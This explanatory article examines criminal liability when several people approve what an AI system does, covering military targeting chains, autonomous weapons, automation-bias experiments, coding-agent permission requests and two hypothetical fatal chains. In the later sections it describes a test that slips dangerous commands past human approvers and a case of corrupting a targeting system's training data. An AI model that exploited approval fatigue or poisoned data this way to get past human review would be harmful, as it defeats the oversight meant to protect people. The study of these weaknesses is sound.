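# Criminal responsibility when many people approve what an AI system does

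## Approval chains for AI systems and what a criminal court must establish

Criminal responsibility for AI systems concerns which people, if any, a court can convict when an AI system carries out a harmful act. This is hardest to answer in large organisations, where several people each approve one part of what the system does and nobody decides on the harm as a whole. The question arises in armies, as it did after the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, and in hospitals and companies that let software act on its own.

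An approval chain is a series of human sign-offs, each covering one part of a process that an AI system then carries out. An approver is anyone whose sign-off the chain requires, from the person who certifies the system to the person who starts it. Approvers may never meet, and one may sign two years before the harm while another signs two seconds before it.

Organisations split decisions for reasons that are mostly older than AI. The most obvious is that no one person knows enough. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US military's manual for choosing what to attack, lists participation by many disciplines as one of four principles of targeting. An intelligence analyst knows what a building is for, a weapons specialist knows what a bomb will do to it, and a lawyer knows the rules on attacking it. Splitting a decision also lets a second person catch the first one's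 mistakes, and lets an organisation reserve its most serious decisions for senior people. The drawback is that each approver sees only a part, and can sincerely believe that somebody else has looked at the rest.

### The six phases of the US joint targeting cycle

The joint targeting cycle is an unusually well-documented approval chain for lethal force. Branches of the US military use it together to select targets, match weapons to them and attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide it into six phases, which can overlap and repeat. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey 2025), a policy paper on AI in targeting, reports that militaries are bringing AI into three of these phases in particular: target development, capabilities analysis and mission execution.

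Phase 1 covers the commander's objectives, targeting guidance and intent. The joint force commander, who runs the whole operation, sets priorities and the criteria for identifying targets. In the same guidance, issued before anyone has proposed a target, the commander can delegate the validation of targets, and even the approval of the final list, to a subordinate.

Phase 2, target development and prioritisation, needs several sign-offs. Analysts open an electronic folder on a potential target, describe what it does for the enemy and choose the points to aim at. Intelligence agencies may then vet the target, giving a view on whether the analysts have described it correctly. Vetting is optional because the agencies could not vet every target. The commander keeps both the authority and the risk, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff say the agencies' answers are not meant to "reduce or share in the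 risk of a strike". In the next step, validation, a board or similar body checks the target against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may use force), and puts it on a target list. Staff also keep a no-strike list of protected places, such as schools and hospitals, and have to update it continuously.

AI has greatly changed the workload of approving targets. The US military's main tool is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which every regional command uses (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*, 2026). Maven draws on more than 179 data feeds, according to GZERO Media (2026), citing the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. It could process about 1,000 targets a day before engineers added large language models and 5,000 a day afterwards, or about one every 17 seconds. Somebody has to sign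 for each target that goes forward, though not for every target the software processes, and there may be fewer people to do it. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes a demonstration in which an Army corps used Maven to do with 20 people the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003.

In Phase 3, capabilities analysis, specialists match weapons to targets and estimate the effects, including harm to civilians. Trained and certified staff normally make that estimate. Under the 2018 manual, the estimate alone does not authorise a strike, and if the expected harm exceeds set criteria, the secretary of defense or the president decides. AI is also used in this phase. According to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the war on Iran and used AI tools to synthesise intelligence, help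 prioritise targets and build strike packages.

Phase 4 is the commander's decision and force assignment. The commander approves, rejects or amends the draft list of prioritised targets, and staff then issue orders to the units. Most people probably picture this approval when they hear that a human decides. But the commander normally relies on a briefing that summarises the plan, and the planners worked from summaries of the target folders. An error in a folder can therefore go unnoticed at both steps without anyone hiding it.

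Phase 5, mission planning and force execution, gives the units a last chance to catch an error. They must consider whether a planned target is accurately located and whether attacking it still serves the objectives, and must identify the target before engaging it. When targets turn up at short notice, usually within the current 24 hours, the units work through a faster sequence called find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The same general standards apply, though analysts may know less about the target. AI already speeds up the "find and fix" steps, according to GZERO Media.

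Phase 6, combat assessment, covers what the attack did and whether to attack again. A sign-off at this stage cannot protect the people already hit, but it can still affect the next strike, because an uncorrected error in the record goes back into the targeting cycle.

This account may already be dated. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine that allows more use of AI in designating targets, according to Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, a news report that relays Bloomberg's reading of internal documents. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a blog post by the software company SoftwareSeni, goes further and says that commanders would supervise strikes that AI initiates and hold a veto, rather than approve each engagement in advance as they used to. The post is a second-hand reading of a text the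 Pentagon has not released, so its claim deserves caution. If it is right, the sign-off in Phase 4 matters much less, and a failure to stop a strike matters more.

### Decision-support systems, autonomous weapons and AI agents

Whether a person signs before or after the machine picks a target depends on the kind of system. A decision-support system recommends an action, such as striking a particular target, and a person must accept the recommendation before anything happens. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action, so a person's last decision may concern only a place, a period and a type of target.

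An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools, software or machines. The term doesn't specify what role a human plays. An agent that searches intelligence files and drafts options for a commander is decision support, but the same agent in control of armed drones may be an autonomous weapon. In June 2026 the Pentagon, now called the US Department of War, announced Agent Network, a set of agents that scan intelligence and operational systems and turn the findings into options for commanders within seconds. The department says Agent Network doesn't autonomously select or strike targets, which would make it decision support.

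It is less clear which systems the definitions cover. Dorsey quotes a working definition from UN talks in November 2024, under which a lethal autonomous weapon can "identify and/or select, and engage a target" without human intervention in those tasks. Under that wording, a weapon that merely recognises a target a person chose beforehand might qualify. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. Definitions of AI agents are also unsettled. According to *Lost in Definition*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, industry is largely writing the first definitions, and inconsistent ones undermine purchasing, testing and oversight.

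Labels can also understate what a system does. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) examines the Israeli military's reported use of such systems since October 2023. It argues that systems presented as mere aids increasingly identify, select and nominate targets, and can exclude people from legally significant decisions. Officials tend to answer that a human always makes the final decision. Even if that is true, a prosecutor would want to know what that person could see at the time and what they could still have stopped.

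### The courts and the law they apply

International criminal law holds individuals, and not only states, responsible for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. Its modern history begins at Nuremberg, where the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union tried leading Nazis in 1945 and 1946. Several defendants argued that international law bound only states. The judges replied that crimes are committed "by men, not by abstract entities". The same reasoning counts against blaming "the system" when an AI causes harm, and it is one reason lawyers keep looking for a responsible person.

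In the 1990s the UN Security Council set up two temporary tribunals, the ICTY for the former Yugoslavia (1993) and the ICTR for Rwanda (1994). They produced most of the detailed case law on how leaders, officials and helpers share responsibility for a crime. In 1998 states adopted the Rome Statute, a treaty creating a permanent court, the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. The treaty took effect in 2002. The ICC can normally try only crimes committed by nationals of its member states or on their territory, and only where national authorities don't genuinely deal with the case. The United States is not a member.

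The temporary tribunals and the ICC apply slightly different law. The ICTY and ICTR relied on customary international law, the rules that states follow in practice because they regard them as binding, whether or not a treaty contains them. Many of the acts these tribunals judged took place before the tribunals existed, and the judges did not want to punish anyone under a rule invented afterwards. The ICC applies the Rome Statute first. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, points out that the customary rules on taking part in a crime do not always match the Statute's.

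Customary law and the Rome Statute differ on the mental state required for aiding a crime, and the difference can decide a case. Suppose a contractor supplies targeting software to a militia, knows that the militia will use it to massacre villagers, and cares only about the fee. Under the customary rule as the ICTY applied it, someone who knowingly gives substantial help to a crime can be guilty of aiding it. Article 25 of the Rome Statute requires that the helper act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. The contractor might well be convicted under the customary rule but acquitted at the ICC.

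### What a prosecutor must prove

A prosecutor must prove that a crime occurred before establishing who is responsible for it, and a civilian's death alone does not prove one. The law of war forbids attacks directed at civilians and attacks likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. Breaking these rules is generally not enough for a conviction at the ICC, whose Statute punishes intentionally directing an attack at civilians or launching one in the knowledge that it will cause clearly excessive harm. An honest mistake about what a building contains may be disastrous and breach the duty to take precautions without being a war crime, so many cases about bad data could end before the court considers who was responsible.

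If there was a crime, the court must then establish what this particular defendant did, or failed to do despite a duty, and how that contributed to it. In an approval chain the conduct is usually a signature, which can make causation hard to prove. It may be unclear, for example, whether the strike would have gone ahead without the legal adviser's approval. Sometimes the only evidence is a log entry with a name and a time.

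The court must then establish the mental element, meaning what the accused must have intended, known or foreseen to be guilty. Unless another rule applies, Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge. Under Article 30, a person intends a consequence if he means to cause it or knows that it will follow in the ordinary course of events. Coco imagines a general who sends an autonomous weapon into a city although he knows that it has mistaken civilians for fighters before. The weapon destroys a school and kills children. The court would have to decide whether the general knew this would happen or only saw a serious risk and went ahead anyway. The second is recklessness, and whether it is enough for guilt depends on the crime and the court. A general who had never heard of the earlier incidents would be much less likely to be convicted, even if the same weapon caused the same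 deaths.

Last, the prosecutor must show that the defendant's part in the crime fits a mode of liability, a form of involvement for which the law holds a person guilty. A principal commits the crime alone, jointly with others or through another person. An accessory contributes to a crime that someone else commits, for example by ordering or aiding it. International courts can also convict people who joined a common plan, and superiors who failed to prevent or punish the crimes of subordinates they controlled.

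These rules developed for cases in which a human being, such as a guard, a soldier or a member of a firing squad, carried out the final act. Aiding a crime requires that someone else commit it. When a machine performs the last step, there may be no such person, and the modes of liability that depend on another person's crime might not apply. Coco reports that most scholars reject convicting the machine itself, because an AI system as usually understood has neither intent nor awareness, and because it is unclear what punishing one would involve. They treat AI as a tool and look for the people who made, deployed or operated it.

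A court must also answer these questions separately for each defendant. In its 1999 *Tadić* judgment, the ICTY's appeals chamber called personal culpability the foundation of criminal responsibility, so nobody is criminally responsible for a crime in which they took no part. A prosecutor therefore can't combine the data officer's knowledge, the commander's authority and the operator's action to convict all three unless something links them, such as a shared plan.

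### Many hands and the responsibility gap

The political theorist Dennis Thompson gave this difficulty its usual name, the problem of many hands, in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials. So many officials contribute to what a government does, he observed, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson preferred to judge people one at a time, by asking whether an official's act or omission helped cause the outcome and whether ignorance or compulsion excused it. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that person may have known or controlled little, and he rejected blaming everyone or the institution, because that ignores the difference between an official who pushed a policy through and one who fought it. Criminal courts take an approach similar to Thompson's, but with much stricter tests.

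AI increases the number of people and organizations that may shape what a system does. Coco includes programmers, engineers, companies, soldiers and political leaders among them, and adds a "problem of many things", which refers to the training data and other inputs that no single person controls or fully knows.

A responsibility gap is a harm that looks like a crime but for which no person meets the legal conditions of guilt. The term comes from the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who used it in 2004 in a broader, moral sense. He argued that people are responsible for an ordinary machine because they can predict and control it. A machine that keeps learning in use may do things that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted, so it seems unfair to blame either. Robert Sparrow applied this concern to weapons in 2007. He concluded that neither the programmer, the commanding officer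 nor the machine itself could fairly be blamed for a war crime by a truly autonomous weapon. Since waging war justly requires that someone be responsible for the deaths, he thought it wrong to use such weapons.

Some scholars doubt that the gap is real, or at least that it is wide. They argue that people still define how an AI system functions, so its autonomy need not break the causal link to them. Coco separates violations *with* AI, for which human actors remain responsible, from violations *by* AI, where the system acts autonomously and unpredictably and it may be impossible to trace the harm to anyone's wrongful act. Much of the dispute depends on how often AI systems act in ways their users don't expect.

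Approval chains suggest that gaps in criminal responsibility may not depend on unforeseeable machine behavior, which was what worried Matthias and Sparrow. A thoroughly predictable machine, given a wrong record, can kill someone after six people have each been a little careless. If none of the six knew enough or did enough to be guilty, no one can be convicted.

### Two test chains

Two hypothetical cases test the doctrines on this kind of failure. In both, the machine works as designed, one outdated record causes a death, and any approver who had checked the record could have prevented the death.

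In the military chain, an army at war uses an AI agent to direct armed drones. Its target database lists a building as an ammunition depot. Enemy forces emptied the depot four years ago, and a civilian caretaker now lives there. Once the operator starts the agent, it chooses which building on the approved list to attack, which drone to use and when to strike. Because nobody confirms the individual strike, the agent is also an autonomous weapon. It strikes the depot and kills the caretaker.

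In the civilian chain, a hospital uses an AI agent to prepare medication orders and send them to bedside pumps. The agent takes its limits from a dose table. For one heart drug, the table still gives the old maximum, which the medicines regulator halved last year. A doctor approves a batch of 60 orders, a pump delivers a dose that is far too high, and a patient dies.

| Approver | What the approver signs | The check that would have exposed the record |
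|---|---|---|
| **Military chain** | | |
| Reviewer | The agent is fit for use | Comparing the test targets, which include the depot, with recent images |
| Data officer | The target database is up to date | Reading the date on the depot's record |
| Analyst | The nominated target is valid | Ordering a new image of the building |
| Legal adviser | The attack is lawful | Asking how old the evidence is |
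| Commander | The target list | Opening the depot's folder |
| Operator | The agent may start | Looking at live drone video of the listed buildings |
| **Civilian chain** | | |
| Vendor's release manager | The new version, with its dose table | Comparing the table with the regulator's notices |
| Clinical safety committee | The agent may work on the wards | Comparing the table with the hospital's own guidelines |
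| Administrator | The agent may read records and control pumps | Reading the table's date on the settings page |
| Doctor | Each batch of orders | Looking up the current maximum for the drug |

The hospital death is not an international crime, so neither the ICC nor a tribunal like the ICTY could try it. A national court would try it, probably as manslaughter or negligent homicide, for which serious carelessness is enough in many countries. Such carelessness would rarely support a war crimes conviction, so the approvers in the hospital may be more likely to go to prison than those in the army.

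No approver in either chain wants anyone to die or knows that the record is wrong, and each assumes that somebody else has checked it. Small changes to these facts can matter a great deal. For example, if the data officer had seen the four-year-old date and signed anyway, a prosecutor would have evidence of what at least one person in the chain knew.

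## How people approve AI recommendations in practice

An approver's signature shows that they agreed, but not how carefully they considered the decision. That depends on what they could see, how long they had, what they could check and what consequences they would have faced for refusing. How much of this a court can reconstruct later depends on what the system recorded.

### Inside a single approval

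The doctor in the hospital chain approves medication orders in batches of 60. Each line on her screen lists a patient, a drug and a dose, with a green mark if the dose is below the limit. The screen doesn't show where the limit came from or how old it is, so she can't see the mistake, which is in the information behind the green mark.

Suppose a doctor has three minutes before her ward round to approve a batch of 60 drug orders, or three seconds per order. In that time she can notice a missing name or an absurd dose, but she can't look up a drug's current maximum. A careful doctor and a careless one would probably both approve the batch.

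She could still check an order, but nothing marks the one for the heart drug as more doubtful than the rest, and some checks that seem useful would not reveal the error. If she asks the agent to justify the dose, it will cite its dose table, and she will read the same outdated number again. The commander in the military chain could have the same problem if he asks whether the depot is a valid target and the answer comes from the faulty database.

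Refusing an AI recommendation is more work than approving it. A clinician can approve an order with one click, but to refuse it she may have to type a reason, write a new order by hand and explain to a nurse why a patient is still waiting. On most days the AI's order would have been fine anyway.

When a patient dies after someone approves an AI system's recommendation, the log may contain only the approver's name, a time and the word "approved". An investigator would learn much more from a copy of the screen as the approver saw it, along with a record of how long it was open and which details they clicked on. Without these, it may be impossible to tell whether the approver read the part of the recommendation that caused the death.

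*Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) warns that a human in the loop can be "ornamental", giving a reassuring appearance of control without affecting the decision. It adds that focusing on the last human step draws attention away from earlier stages, such as preparing the data. Both test chains go wrong at those earlier stages. Bode's argument is conceptual, but experiments give some idea of how often people fail to correct a machine.

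### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its reliability justifies. It can lead someone to follow wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the system raised no alarm.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for automation bias. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aeroplane's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the suggestion was right.

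Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received a suggestion. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% among people with somewhat more, and fell to 16% among those with the most. People who know a little about AI may trust it too much. However, these figures measure influence more than error, because changing an answer isn't a mistake if the suggestion was right.

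*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) measured how often people switched to a wrong AI answer. In May 2025, the researchers gave the earlier study's test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from that study. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the comparison group switched about equally often for both.

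Kahn and colleagues suggest that training may explain the difference, though they don't claim to have proved it. The cadets were also better at identifying aeroplanes. They got 77% right in the practice rounds, while the comparison group got 52%, about what guessing would produce. People who can do a task themselves have less reason to defer to advice, so an officer who can't judge a target without the software may behave more like the comparison group.

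Medical specialists follow wrong AI advice too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their estimate from one side of a 25% threshold to the AI's side. The change corrected a mistake in 29 cases, but in the other 38, about 7% of all assessments, it replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Time pressure did not change that rate but seemed to make the errors larger.

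Rates of 4% to 9% probably understate the danger in an approval chain. They appear to be shares of all the cases with AI advice, including the many in which the advice was right, but the danger depends on how often people catch a record that is wrong. Participants in these experiments also gave their own answer before they saw the machine's, whereas an approver normally sees the recommendation first.

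An experiment closer to those conditions had much worse results. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 40 mammograms with AI suggestions, and made 12 of the suggestions deliberately wrong. According to the summary in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), wrong suggestions reduced correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

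The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked with AI-suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort. The doctor is in the same position if refusing an order takes longer than approving it.

A good track record can make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people made more errors of over-reliance with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. But rejecting good advice can also be deadly. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after rejecting what Kahn and colleagues describe as a correct identification by the ship's combat system. A court that treated every acceptance of bad advice as a crime might push approvers towards rejecting good advice.

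### Permission requests from AI agents

AI companies have published figures on a more routine kind of approval. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex write and run software, and in their more cautious settings they ask permission before running a command that might do damage. A developer may see dozens or hundreds of these requests a day, which can lead to approval fatigue, where people see so many requests that they stop paying close attention.

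Users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, or 97%, according to its later post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high acceptance rate proves little by itself, because most commands are harmless. OpenAI has a second AI that can review such requests in place of the user, and it approves about 99% of them, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026).

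A better measure is how many dangerous requests people catch. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic had an interest in this result, which it used to justify replacing most requests with an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had little to lose, because they worked in a test environment. But that was true throughout each session, so it can't easily explain why they caught fewer commands as they received more requests.

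Claude Code's users are much more critical when the agent asks them to approve a whole plan, and they reject 39% of these plans. Some of these rejections are surely about taste rather than danger. Still, people seem more willing to think about an occasional question on what the agent plans to do than about a constant stream of individual commands.

Many users avoid approval requests altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they may be watching for trouble instead of approving each step.

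Other users approve whole categories in advance. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes an option to approve a type of action for the rest of a session. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which covers nearly anything a programmer might do.

With OpenAI's automated reviewer switched on, Codex stops for human approval roughly 200 times less often than in manual mode, so the last human decision may be the choice to switch the reviewer on. A developer who made that choice an hour earlier never saw the command that did the damage, which changes what a court could say the developer approved.

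### More reviewers, less care

Organisations add approvers partly to make up for weak individual checks. If six people each had the testers' 13.6% chance of catching an error, and checked independently, at least one would catch it about 58% of the time. That chance would be lower if each person checked less carefully because the others were there.

Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In an experiment that John Darley and Bibb Latané published in 1968, participants heard what seemed to be another participant having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else was listening, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening too.

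Linda Skitka and colleagues tested automation bias in this way in 2000, comparing two-person crews with people working alone on simulated flight tasks. The crews were as likely as individuals to follow a wrong automated instruction or miss a problem the system hadn't flagged. Neither experiment involved a chain of officials who never meet. They may trust each other more than crew members do, or less, because they can't see how carefully the others work.

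Sharing a decision with a machine may also make people feel less responsible for it. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. An analyst who wrongly accepts the software's recommendation may feel that they only let it go ahead, whereas wrongly overriding it is clearly an action. Accountability seems to help, since Skitka's team found in another experiment from 2000 that people made fewer automation-bias errors when they had to answer for their accuracy.

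### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

The best-known account of hurried approvals in war concerns two Israeli decision-support systems, Lavender and Gospel. According to *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024), most public information about these systems comes from +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call, whose journalists interviewed Israeli military insiders. Gospel reportedly recommends buildings to attack. Lavender reportedly gives each of Gaza's 2.3 million inhabitants a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be active in the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

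According to these insiders, intelligence staff checked samples of Lavender's target list for the first two weeks of the war. They stopped when they estimated from a sample that the list was 90% accurate, and the military then treated it as an order. Staff reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each target, checking that it was a man. If the 90% figure is right, 100 of every 1,000 people on the list didn't belong there, and the 20-second check could only catch the women among them.

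The sampling, the error rate and the 20 seconds all come from testimony. The scale of the bombing is better documented, because the Israeli military itself reported attacking 15,000 targets in the first 35 days. It has also acknowledged using AI tools to help identify targets.

In June 2024 it denied that the machines make the decisions. It said that both systems only help analysts cross-reference intelligence, and that human analysts always identify the targets. Outsiders can't easily check this. Even if it is true, the review may not have been careful, since an analyst could formally identify every target and still spend only 20 seconds on each.

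Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. Relying on later press reporting, they argue that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. If so, the case against the analysts is weaker and the case against the commanders is stronger, because anyone who sets such a threshold should expect that some of the people above it will have been misidentified.

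### What a hurried sign-off could prove in court

Suppose the log shows that the doctor approved all 60 orders in 40 seconds. That would be strong evidence that she didn't look up the heart drug's maximum dose, but it wouldn't explain why.

Her haste could show carelessness if she had the time and means to make a check that a competent doctor would have made. A prosecutor would want to know how long her colleagues took over similar batches and what her training required. The defence could cite the experiments in which most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command and experienced radiologists usually failed when the AI was wrong. The prosecution could reply that the West Point cadets did better than the public, and that a court should expect more of trained professionals.

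Prosecutors would need evidence of what she knew to prove that she accepted a risk, because recklessness requires that she saw the danger. A colleague's warning that the table was out of date, or her own earlier complaints about wrong doses, would matter a great deal. In Gaza, the reported 90% accuracy figure would be similar evidence, but only against people who had heard of it.

Her haste could also result from a badly designed approval step. If every doctor on the ward approved batches in under a minute because the hospital allowed no more time, the log is better evidence against the managers than against her. Staffing plans, software tests and earlier complaints would then matter more than her signature. The research on automation bias could also count against the managers, because someone who knows that people can miss six out of seven dangerous requests, and still relies on a click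 as the only safeguard, can hardly claim that its failure was unexpected.

*Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) proposes that courts adapt accessory liability to cover anyone who relies on an AI system while knowing that the way they use it raises the risk of a crime. The proposal, which is not settled law, would fit a commander who knew the error rate and ordered 20-second reviews much better than the analyst who carried them out, although the analyst's name may be the easiest to find in the log.

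## Who commits the act when a machine carries it out

Accessory liability, which Scharf and Bazzy want to adapt for people who rely on AI, depends on someone else's crime. A man who sells a rifle to a would-be murderer may be guilty of aiding murder, but not if the buyer never fires it. The principal doesn't have to be on trial, and courts have convicted accessories when the killer was dead or unknown, but someone must have committed or at least attempted the crime.

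When unknown soldiers massacre a village, judges can infer from the killings that whoever fired meant to kill. They can't draw that inference about an AI agent, which in law has no intentions. Coco concludes that if a fully autonomous system performed all of the conduct, there is no crime for anyone to have aided, unless the law comes to treat machines as persons capable of guilt. Spadaro (2023) argues in *A Weapon is No Subordinate* that superior responsibility has the same weakness, because it requires a punishable subordinate who committed a complete crime. In the military test chain, the analyst and the legal adviser who assisted a strike would therefore go free unless a human counts as its principal.

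A principal can be missing either because no human performed the act or because the humans who performed it had no guilty mind. Lawyers have a fairly good answer to the first problem but much less to offer on the second.

### Whether a weapon can act

A few scholars think machines do act in the legal sense. The best known is Gabriel Hallevy, who defines an act as a physical performance, whether or not anyone willed it. By that definition, a robot acts whenever it moves its arm, even if a person is steering it by remote control.

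Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, rejects the view that the machine itself commits the act. Under the traditional theory, an act is a bodily movement, or a failure to move, that expresses a person's will. Software has no will to express, however unpredictable it is. Under another theory, common in Germany and the Netherlands, any conduct with a social impact is an act, but Gaeta doubts that AI systems have enough social standing yet for their behaviour to qualify.

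If AI is a tool, as most scholars hold, an autonomous weapon is merely a means of warfare. Governments took a similar position in 2019, when they agreed in UN talks on autonomous weapons that humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons because accountability can't pass to machines. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) points out that this principle leaves open how a court would hold a particular human responsible.

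Gaeta first separates an act from its circumstances. For the war crime of attacking civilians, the act is directing or launching an attack, and the circumstance is that civilians are its object. Whoever employs the weapon performs the act, even if an algorithm finds, selects and engages the target. If the system fails and hits civilians, the failure affects the circumstance but does not change who attacked. Lawyers already reason this way about a missile that goes astray, attributing the attack to the person who launched it. The remaining question is whether the user had the required mental element.

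Criminal courts seem to treat cars in much the same way. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light near Los Angeles and killed two people, and a court convicted the driver. Tesla sells Autopilot as an aid that the driver must supervise. Gaeta thinks this is why the software's part in the driving apparently made no difference.

Her argument is convincing when one person uses one weapon. It is less helpful in an approval chain, because "user" in her argument means either the operator or the commander who decides to use the weapon, and these are different people in the military chain.

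### Which sign-off launches the attack

The ICC applies the Elements of Crimes, which breaks each crime into elements that the prosecutor must prove. Case Matrix Network's *Art. 8(2)(b)(i) Attacking civilians*, part of an online digest of international case law, lists five elements for attacking civilians in a war between states. The ICC's *Article 8 (2) (e)* gives nearly the same elements for civil wars.

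| Element | Military chain |
|---|---|
| The conduct took place in an international armed conflict and was associated with it | Yes, if the enemy is another state |
| The perpetrator knew the facts that made it an armed conflict | Yes, for anyone who signed during the war |
| The perpetrator directed an attack | Depends on which sign-off counts |
| The object of the attack was civilians not taking direct part in hostilities | Arguable, because the agent struck a building with a civilian in it |
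| The perpetrator intended civilians to be the object | No, unless someone knew about the caretaker |

The separate war crime of attacking civilian objects may fit better, since an empty depot where a caretaker lives is probably no longer a military target. That crime also requires intent.

Neither crime requires a death under the Rome Statute. The trial judges found that Bosco Ntaganda, a Congolese militia commander, had ordered a soldier to fire a grenade launcher at civilians walking on a slope. His lawyers argued that a grenade fired from under 200 metres would have caused carnage. The ICC (2021) rejected this argument on appeal, upholding the trial judges' view that the shooter might have missed. By contrast, Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that many national laws follow, makes an unlawful attack a war crime only if it causes death or serious injury. Bo and colleagues expect that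 causal link to be harder to prove with autonomous weapons, because it can be unclear how the system reached its decision.

The Case Matrix Network quotes an ICC ruling that the crime is committed "when the attack (or the act of violence) is launched". In the military chain, this suggests that the operator commits it, because the operator starts the agent. But the operator may know less about the depot than anyone else who signed.

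The Statute's word for the act, however, is "directing" an attack. Gaeta suggests in a footnote that "directing" seems to cover every step of the decision-making, and "launching" only the actual use of violence. If she is right, the commander who approves the target list directs the attack, and perhaps the analyst who validates the depot does too. An earlier decision in the Ntaganda case also supports a broad reading. According to the Case Matrix Network, the judges held that whether conduct is an attack depends on its consequences, particularly whether death, injury or damage was intended or foreseeable. But the judges were considering shelling, sniping and pillage, and applying their reasoning to someone who signs off on a database would extend it considerably.

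Under a broad reading, everyone who signs off on an attack commits it, but each person would be guilty only if they also had the required mental state. The people behind the operator could still be held responsible under other legal rules if a narrow reading treated only the operator as the attacker.

Even a broad reading may not cover the reviewer who certified the agent. Gaeta argues that programmers can't normally commit war crimes, because they usually work in peacetime and their work has no link to a particular conflict. Marta Bo disagrees, arguing that programmers partly decide how a weapon will behave and so keep some control over it after delivery. A reviewer who certified the agent during the war, for use in that war, would be easier to link to the conflict.

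Once the agent is running, the last human decision may be whether to stop it. Suppose the operator watches the live video, sees the caretaker hanging out his washing, and does nothing. Coco thinks a user who has a duty to stop the system and deliberately doesn't could be guilty as a perpetrator. Bo and colleagues consider the question unsettled. The delegates drafting the Rome Statute dropped a general rule on omissions because they couldn't agree on one. If commanders move from approving strikes to holding a veto over them, as SoftwareSeni says they will under the new US doctrine, the outcome of many cases could depend on this gap in the Statute.

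Bo and colleagues note that no war crime provision punishes failing to take required precautions, so the skipped checks in the military chain are not war crimes in themselves. At most, they could help prove that a commander meant to hit civilians.

### A deceiver who uses the system as a tool

Suppose the data officer knows that the depot is empty and that the caretaker lives there. He wants to frighten the remaining civilians out of the district, so he changes the record to show that a patrol saw ammunition in the building last month. The other approvers sign as before, the operator starts the agent, and the caretaker dies.

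The false entry defeats several of the checks that would have saved the caretaker in the original chain. If the legal adviser asks how old the evidence is, he or she will be told it is a month old, and the commander will find the same date in the folder. Only a new image or the live video could still expose the mistake.

Coco discusses a similar case, in which a cyberwarfare specialist corrupts the training data of an enemy's targeting system so that it will mistake hospitals and shelters for military targets. The enemy, unaware of the change, deploys the system, and it strikes civilians. Although the specialist neither owns nor deploys the weapon, Coco would treat him as a direct perpetrator, someone who carries out the crime himself, because corrupting the data is like pulling a trigger.

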